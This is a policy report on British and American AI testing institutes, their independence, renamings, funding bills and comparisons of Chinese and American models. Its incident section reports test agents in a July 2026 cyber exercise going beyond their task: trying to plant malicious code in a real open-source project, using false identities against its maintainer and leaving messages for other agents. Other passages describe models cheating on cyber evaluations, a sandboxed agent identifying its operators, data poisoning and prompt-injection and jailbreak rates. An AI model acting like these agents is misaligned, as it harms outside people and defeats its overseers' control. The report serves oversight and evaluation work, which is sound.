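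According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. This is better evidence of quality than anything AISI could write about itself, because rival testers can read the code and have no reason to adopt poor software. But because they share the software, if Inspect scored a certain kind of answer wrongly, several institutes could publish the same wrong number and appear to confirm one another.

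AISI can't be equally open about the tests themselves, because a good set of questions about making a biological weapon is partly a guide to making one. Published answers may also end up in a later model's training data, which could make the test useless. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on an internet forum, recommends that AI companies publish their questions and methods unless that would be dangerous, in which case they should publish a small subset and offer to share more with governments, auditors and other developers. This compromise would also suit an institute.

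Outsiders can therefore check AISI's work most easily where the stakes are lowest, and they have to take its findings on biological and chemical weapons largely on trust. Joint testing helps a little, because a second government's experts could object to a poor method even if the public never saw it. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

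### Ties to the security agencies

Some of the knowledge needed to design a useful weapons test is classified. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described access to such knowledge as the particular advantage of state evaluators. A private tester can ask a model about published biology but may not know which missing step keeps a hostile group from building a weapon.

The advantage comes with limits on who can do the work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for its technical posts, according to its guidance for applicants, and not every post requires vetting. But in *Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a chemical and biological specialist, it asked for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance largely restricted to UK nationals and usually requiring at least ten years of residence. The people with the best technical reputations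 may therefore be unable to see or criticise some of the institute's most sensitive results.

Developers have reason to prefer testers with strong security. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, warned in the spring of 2026 that every new way for outsiders to access a powerful model is also a route for theft or espionage. *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, an article about the warning in the Croatian magazine Bug, reports that developers, evaluators and governments define secure access differently. The main risks RUSI identified were ordinary, such as stolen passwords and access that nobody had revoked. An institute that works with the NCSC should be good at preventing these.

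Secret reporting reduces public scrutiny. When AISI tells officials about a weapons risk in secret, university laboratories cannot repeat the work, and journalists cannot ask why a later result was milder.

### Public money and company partners

A private evaluator that depends on fees has to consider whether its client will come back. The client usually chooses the evaluator too, and no uniform rules govern this lopsided relationship, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Taxpayers fund AISI, so a company can't reduce AISI's budget by hiring a more lenient evaluator.

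AISI nevertheless works closely with the companies it tests. In October 2025 it published a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model by planting harmful material in its training data. AISI signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

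That study found that such attacks may be easier than experts had believed. Working with a company evidently doesn't rule out a finding that is unwelcome to the industry, though this one concerned every developer and not Anthropic in particular.

The Microsoft partnership could also leave AISI's researchers partly evaluating their own work, if they help the company improve its safeguards and later test them. For this reason, financial regulators limit how far accountants may advise the companies they audit. AISI has less to gain than an accountant because it does not depend on fees, but researchers still like to see their own ideas succeed. AISI could reduce the problem by assigning different people to advising and testing.

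### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI's tests caused trouble outside its own systems for the first known time. The fullest account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access so they could download tools. Many other evaluators did the same at the time.

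On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Researchers began reading the agent's record within minutes and found that it had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, so some of this activity could have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

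AISI then searched all 122 runs, partly by automated scanning and partly by hand.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's campaign, which used false identities against the project's maintainer, who refused its code. An agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this, even in the same exercise.

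AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded and only people's vigilance had stopped them.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to finish without going outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It also admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. But the set-up doesn't explain everything, since in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

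AISI had better reason than most testers to anticipate the incident. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run models, had worked out which organisation it was in and identified one of its operators. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had also been giving other testers software for isolating agents since August 2025, when it released *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. By its own account, AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

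AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether the next step would be harmful. The model would agree that attacking the target was harmful and then attack it anyway, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It sometimes wrongly concluded that a target was simulated, but never wrongly concluded that one was real. These mistakes all favoured carrying on, which AISI called "motivated reasoning".

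### The changes after the incident

AISI promised three changes before it would resume its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Staff would have to justify internet access each time. New monitoring would be able to block out-of-bounds actions during a test. Test designers would assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task had a permitted solution. AISI also began auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

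Eastern Eye reported that AISI had suspended further testing of Mythos and told the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, about the incident. On 1 October AISI wrote that it had made the three promised changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described the changes as the first phase of a longer effort.

### Whether disclosure repaired trust

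AISI published its account and a 35-page technical report about a week after the alert. Anthropic said it was "grateful to the UK AISI for their leadership on this incident", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI said that such incidents showed the need to work with outside evaluators on better testing environments. Neither company was a neutral judge, because their own models had done the damage and both had recently disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems.

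In *Incident Report*, a post on his programming blog, Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 5 August that "it happened again", and that this time the government's own institute, AISI, had "accidentally attacked other companies". Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power. That is an unlikely explanation for AISI's incident, because the institute doesn't sell the models and had to admit to poor supervision.

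Onwurah's letter of 4 September is perhaps stronger evidence, because she asked the government four questions about OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in but none about the similar failure at AISI a month earlier. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still called the institute "highly effective". The companies' behaviour also counts for more than their statements. About a month after the incident, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off.

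Disclosure probably kept the trust of people who already dealt with AISI, because they could see that the institute had found the problem itself, reported its own errors and stopped the tests. Disclosure did less to show that AISI can contain a dangerous model. Only a period of safe testing can show that, preferably with an outside check. In August AISI said it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, carry out an independent review, but its posts up to 26 October did not include a result.

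### Non-profit and private evaluators

Private testers made much the same mistake that summer. Anthropic disclosed four incidents and said all of them happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The Israeli company Irregular was the outside tester in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Public ownership therefore neither caused nor prevented this kind of failure, although AISI had opened the connection on purpose and the private tester had left it open by accident.

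On 31 August Anthropic announced new rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that these organisations must keep the models on isolated computers with no internet access by default, check the computers' security beforehand and monitor the models throughout. The rules are sensible, and AISI adopted similar ones for itself. But they also mean that Anthropic sets the conditions for testing its own models, and outside testers must accept them or lose the work.

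*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a way to weaken that hold. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and decide which auditor examined which company. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system but would not choose their own auditors.

The federation's proponents prefer this to testing by a government agency because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. They also say that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors the companies select. That overlooks AISI and CAISI, though it fairly describes much of the remaining work.

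The companies with the most to hide could decline to join the proposed opt-in scheme, unless customers or insurers came to expect an audit. Political pressure on agencies could also reach the clearinghouse, since it would be a federal body that directly oversees the auditors.

Accreditation also requires agreement on what counts as a competent test, which researchers do not yet have. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that tests often reveal little outside their specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents. A licence could confirm that an auditor had followed the approved method, but not that the method predicts anything.

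AISI could help write such standards. In October 2026 it offered to work with developers on best practice that might later become formal standards, but it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for British testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories and inspectors, certify the firms that meet them. They note that this would widen AISI's remit and need a political decision.

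Some work would still have to stay with government. AISI can build a weapons test from classified intelligence and take the result straight to a minister, whether or not a company would pay for the test. A private firm could get security clearance for some of its staff, but the government would decide whom to clear and what they could see, so the firm would lose some of the independence that made it useful.

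Private and non-profit bodies can do other things that AISI and CAISI cannot. A large group of accredited auditors could examine many more companies than one institute with about a hundred technical staff. A non-profit can publish a result that embarrasses a minister, whereas the White House stopped CAISI's model reports with an instruction. It can also investigate a government tester. METR has already published an independent review of the OpenAI incident, and nobody inside the British government could review AISI's own incident as independently.

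## Renaming, reorganisation and changes of mandate

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025, less than four months apart. They gave different reasons for the new names, and the work that followed also differed. In 2026 both governments tied their institutes more closely to the office of the head of government, and the leadership of both institutes changed.

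### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle called the changes a "logical next step" but promised the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told parliament that the name better fit the priorities the team had always had, as Parallel Parliament records. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, also said it had focused on security from the start.

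AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as the use of AI to make images of child abuse. It also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus, according to the press release. Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

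At the end of the letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this. The press release did not mention risks from the models themselves. Kyle therefore still supported research on keeping AI systems under control, although he did not publicise it in Munich.

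The trade website UKAuthority quoted a critic who was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He feared that the government would fail to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. The government had made that promise, but it is harder to show that AISI abandoned much work on bias. None of the AI Security Institute's listed posts about the organisation from 2023 and 2024 has bias in its title. Its first technical post, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents and safeguards.

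Alignment research grew after the renaming. Within a month, AISI set out its approach to technical remedies for misuse and loss of control, and in May 2025 it published a research agenda. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. New partners brought the project's total funding to £27 million. Before the renaming, in October 2024, AISI had invited applications for grants on "systemic" safety of up to £200,000 each. It made 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total.

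The February 2025 press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Although a different unit of AISI's parent department negotiated it, the agreement gave the department a stake in the success of a company whose models AISI tests. The renaming did not cause this conflict of interest.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day as prime minister, in July 2026. According to Verdict, a business technology website, most of its work on research funding and AI regulation went to an enlarged business department, while the culture department took over telecoms and the Government Digital Service. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI. The business magazine Raconteur reported that Kanishka Narayan, previously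 a junior minister, became minister of state for AI, serving in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend cabinet.

AISI's website still named the abolished department at the end of November. This looks like an oversight, because by September the Cabinet Office was publishing announcements about AISI's staff and answering questions about its tests.

Downing Street defended the reorganisation mainly as a way to use technology to drive economic growth. That argument supports moving research funding closer to industrial policy, but has little to do with AISI. A better argument for moving AISI is that its findings concern many departments. If a new model can break into poorly defended networks, that matters to hospitals, banks, power companies and the armed forces, and the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate the departments responsible for them. Dwayne Stewart,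 an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that the changes tightened central control over strategic technologies and could speed up policy if departments built up enough expertise.

However, AISI was already fairly close to the prime minister. Before Burnham took office, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The reorganisation gave the institute itself a position that had partly depended on Leung. She gave up both jobs about two months later.

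Critics objected more to the disruption than to the new arrangement. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former adviser Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". Raconteur cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up, nearly a quarter of AISI's annual budget, and far more in lost productivity. Industry estimates put the delay at about six months. Earlier that year Liz Kendall, the outgoing science secretary, had said that Britain had two years to secure its place in AI, and the delay would use up a quarter of that time.

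Hogarth's warning probably applies more to AISI than to most offices, because its researchers can earn several times as much elsewhere and so have less reason to stay through an unsettled year. The government has published no figures on departures since July. AISI kept working. Within about a week of the alert on 28 July it had published a long report on its own security incident, and by December it had tested two OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range. This output is only a rough guide to staff retention, since a researcher who leaves in September may have finished most of the work that AISI publishes in December.

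The move also makes AISI less independent, which the public argument in July mostly overlooked. AISI now sits in the department that serves the prime minister most directly. It can bring findings to him more easily, but his staff can also more easily influence when and how the public hears of them. Nothing published so far suggests they have. Hogarth publicly criticised the prime minister's decision while chairing the institute, which is some evidence that its leaders can still disagree with the government.

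AISI's leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, and AISI advertised the permanent post in June 2026. Henry de Zoete was writing to parliament as director by September, and by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. The Cabinet Office said Leung had stepped back because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair, advises the new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office on security, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint another prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course".

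### The United States: from institute to center

The Trump administration at first considered a name that kept the word "safety". On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the change was days away and that an early draft of the press release left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The administration has not explained why it dropped the earlier name.

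In the Commerce Department's statement, Lutnick said that people had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, because the institute's guidelines for developers were voluntary and it had no power to limit anybody. He may have been thinking of the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole.

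Several of CAISI's six tasks continued the institute's earlier work, including voluntary agreements with developers, tests for national security risks and work on guidelines. The tasks on foreign rivals and foreign rules were the main additions. Under the statement, CAISI was also to work with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers. The plan also called for the center to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate.

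| | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Name should reflect serious risks with security implications (UK government) | End the use of security as a cover for censorship and regulation (Commerce Department) |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, closer work with defence and security bodies | Comparison with rivals, search for foreign influence, defence of American companies abroad |
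| Dropped or left out | Bias and freedom of speech | The word "safety", and any mention of losing control of AI systems |
| Kept | Tests of dangerous capabilities, research on risks from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, guidelines |

Observers disagreed about what the American change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. They disagreed partly about what counted as the mission, since MacKenzie was looking at the testing, which continued,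 and Carvao at the government's purpose for it.

### Three directors in four months

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, held the post for four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

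It is reasonable to worry about a director who has just left a company that the center tests. But the administration doesn't seem to have applied a general rule, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that July. Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them. If an old job at a company the White House dislikes can end an appointment, good candidates may not apply, and those who do have reason to watch which companies are in favour.

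Chris Fall, who replaced Burns within about a week, had a very different background. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, he has a doctorate in neuroscience, spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had no apparent ties to an AI developer. In June he took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access to two models that the government had placed under export controls.

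Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months in the job, and officials gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He still held both jobs in November.

The technical leadership has been steadier. The then commerce secretary named Christiano to the institute's leadership team in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He kept his title when the president changed and when the institute was renamed. The center could therefore keep testing models, but it had nobody at the top who could defend its work to the White House full-time, just as other officials were trying to take control of testing.

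### The bills in Congress

Commerce secretaries created CAISI by their own decision, and a later secretary could abolish it. In February 2026 two senators from each party introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would establish the center in statute and make it easier for the government to hire AI experts. It would also require NIST to develop teams that attack and defend AI systems, and to develop standards for detecting and watermarking synthetic content. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

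The House Science Committee unanimously approved the House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call. The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million.

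The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, a limit that could matter as much as the budget for a testing office.

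OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The company may be doing this because it finds the center's tests useful, and it may also prefer one federal tester to a variety of state laws. The center should welcome the money, but it would be awkward if its budget came to depend on lobbying by a company it examines.

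A more ambitious draft, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The House bill would only require a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

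Neither the full House nor the full Senate appears to have voted on any of these measures by the end of November 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce them.

A law establishing the center would protect it better from abolition than from interference. In 2026 the White House removed the center's director and told the center to stop publishing reports on named models, and it could have done both even if the center had been a statutory body. Published accounts of the bills do not mention protecting the director from dismissal or requiring the center to publish its results. Adding these provisions would address the 2026 interference more directly than a larger budget would.

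### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of two announcements he made that autumn that could affect CAISI. The accord calls for risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

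CAISI would be an obvious candidate to review the companies' models or set standards for the reviewers, since it already has agreements with every signatory except Nvidia, which mostly makes chips, or five of the six. But the administration has not publicly given the center either job. If private auditors review the models instead, CAISI could still influence the reviews through its testing guidance, though auditors would be free to ignore it.

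The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in communications and other non-statutory documents. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that for now the order defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence that autumn, presumably to comply. Almost nothing changed except the name, and NIST's web page for the center still listed an assessment under the old one.

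The second announcement may matter more. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days started with the announcement, they end at the beginning of February 2027, though the Force's charter allows an extension or a transfer of its work elsewhere.

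Its other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department. Its subjects overlap heavily with CAISI's in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the reporting of breaches. According to NIST, CAISI published its own guidance that autumn on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing.

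The Force could benefit CAISI, because Clayton will need technical evidence and CAISI is the office best placed to supply the unclassified part. He has also spoken approvingly of how financial regulators developed risk models with banks, which resembles CAISI's work with developers. But the Force could also recommend giving the testing to the intelligence agencies, which Clayton oversees and which already have a classified role under the June 2026 executive order. Until the Force reports, officials have little reason to settle CAISI's powers or budget.

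CAISI was meanwhile moving closer to the White House, through the informal reporting line and the planned transfer of three senior officials. Supporters argue that this could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A similar argument applies to AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, but Burnham announced that transfer formally and put a named minister in charge, whom Parliament can question. CAISI's informal reporting line leaves Congress unsure who gave the center an instruction, which makes instructions harder to object to.

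### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the clearest product of its new mandate. After the renaming, it evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking after its release that November, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

The first evaluation, from September 2025, was the broadest, whereas the assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber ability. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that one American model achieved similar performance at a 35 per cent lower cost on average.

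The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested how easily an outsider could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

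The 94 and 8 per cent figures are rates, so readers can see how large the problem is on both sides. The figure of 12 is a ratio and could describe a rise from 1 per cent to 12 or from 8 per cent to 96, a difference that would matter greatly to a company deciding whether to let such an agent read its email. The result on propaganda depends on who decides that a narrative is misleading. The cost comparison depends on what the user pays, which differs between an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and one that buys access.

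CAISI's duties prevent it from being a neutral judge of foreign models. The Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, has told it to represent American interests abroad and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI dominates. A Brazilian or Indonesian official choosing a model for her ministry could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published results that favoured DeepSeek as quickly.

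CAISI's defenders can reply that DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight models, so anybody who doubts a result can download the model, try the same jailbreak and count how often it works. Few government findings about a foreign competitor are so easy to challenge, and the Chinese companies have both the skill and the motive to expose an exaggerated figure.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that CAISI invented its numbers, but a less complete defence of the comparisons. Apart from gpt-oss, the American models in the DeepSeek evaluation are closed. Outsiders can test them only through the companies' own services, where the companies can change or withdraw them, so DeepSeek's 94 per cent is easier to check than the American models' 8 per cent. If CAISI keeps some questions secret to stop developers from training on them, outsiders cannot repeat those tests exactly. Results can also depend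 on which copy of a model is tested, because a company's own service may include filters that the downloaded files lack.

Repeating a test can't reveal bias in the choice of what to test and publish. CAISI tells American developers about flaws privately, often before release, so that they can fix them, but it publishes the flaws of Chinese models by name. A practical reason is that a closed model's owner can fix it, while nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its users need the warning. But the public record will make Chinese models look worse than American ones even if every measurement in it is correct.

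AISI, which has no duty to promote American industry, also found that leading Chinese models trailed on cyber ability, which supports CAISI's general conclusion. It also worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 assessment. Britain is not fully disinterested either, because it depends on American companies for access to closed models, but it is more independent than a second American agency would be. Leading Chinese models do seem to have trailed the American frontier on these tasks. CAISI's comparisons of propaganda and cost deserve more checking by others before foreign officials rely on them.

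### Protected or narrowed

One common reading of the new names is that ministers chose words politicians liked so that the technical work could continue. Another is that the names signalled that governments were willing to examine fewer risks. Comparing what each institute published before and after its renaming allows a rough test of both readings.

AISI's record fits the second reading poorly. Before February 2025 it published tests of dangerous capabilities, testing software, and joint reports with the Americans on two unreleased models. It has since continued all three kinds of work and added the Alignment Project, studies of emotional reliance on AI and of models that flatter their users, and research on sabotage by models. Several of these subjects have little to do with security in the usual sense. AISI's range widened except that it lost bias as a subject, which anyone who ranks discrimination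 by AI among the most serious risks will regard as a large loss.

The new name did not necessarily protect the work. AISI already had a large budget and government support, and there is no sign that ministers would have closed it if it had kept the word "safety" in its name. Its growth could be due more to that budget and the rapid improvement of AI models than to Kyle's speech in Munich.

The case that renaming protected an institute is stronger in the United States, where Axios wrote that the institute had been "bracing for changes" since Trump took office. An office associated with Biden's AI policy survived, kept much of its task list and still employed its head of AI safety a year later. It also kept doing careful technical work, nearly all of which it could have published under its old name. In 2026 NIST published guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models and a study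 of how to monitor AI systems after release. CAISI agreed to help another federal agency evaluate models before the government buys them, and wrote about agents that cheat in tests. Executive Gov reported that in February it started an initiative on standards for the security and identity of AI agents.

The public now learns less about the American institute's work on American models than it did before the renaming, although CAISI presumably knows more about those models than its predecessor did. In late 2024 the institute and AISI published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI still tests American models, but the model reports that NIST has highlighted on its news pages since the renaming are about Chinese ones.

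The renaming did not cause all of this. The administration ordered the halt in publication a year later, for its own reasons. But Lutnick's statement had already described the center as industry's point of contact and a defender of American technology, a role that gave it little reason to publish the faults of American products. Each reading is therefore partly right about the United States. The new mandate helped preserve the testing, but it also left the public with mostly the results about foreign models.

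## The international network

A foreign official who doubts an American finding about a Chinese model might accept the same finding from ten governments that agreed on the method beforehand. The Network could in principle produce such joint findings. It could also bring in native speakers of languages that no single institute covers, and help governments that are unlikely to get early access to models from developers. In its first two years it made good progress on methods and languages, but published no joint finding about the dangers of a new model.

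### Founding, members and name

The Network grew out of the AI summit in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 governments issued a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November, according to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

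The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025, in San Diego that December and in Seoul in July 2026. In San Diego they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI issued a statement about it on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and a ministerial press release followed the next day. Britain also became the Network's coordinator.

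The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not mention that Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, though Singapore, Canada and Australia have kept the word. The stated purpose had also shifted, from understanding risks and minimising harm in the 2024 mission statement to mostly public trust and the adoption of AI in the press release. However, the new name describes the members' joint work more accurately than the old one, because that work had been about measurement from the start.

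### China and other countries outside

China is the most important country outside the Network. It reportedly has a similar institute, but no Chinese body is on the Network's membership lists or in the reports on its joint tests. The Network also does not appear to have announced any formal tie with a Chinese body.

There are practical reasons to keep China out of the network. Good tests for hacking and weapons contain knowledge that governments guard, and one member, CAISI, is tasked with looking for backdoors in Chinese systems. But people in the members' own countries use Chinese open-weight models, and a Chinese institute could confirm or dispute what the others find. Without one, Beijing can dismiss any joint finding about a Chinese model as the opinion of a group made up largely of American allies. The members have at least tested models in Chinese, with Australia running tests in Mandarin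 and Canada's institute judging responses in Cantonese.

India is not a member either, although the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and no South American country belongs. The United Nations has a much broader membership, and all 193 of its member states backed the resolution that set up its Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposed linking the institutes' work with the panel's. That could give China and India some say in what the institutes measure without making them members.

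### The first joint test

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used school mathematics problems and a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions. Both tests were probably too easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to find out whether they would get the same scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

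| Institute | Mathematics, accuracy | Reading, F1 score | Instructions in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first measured as 89.9%) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
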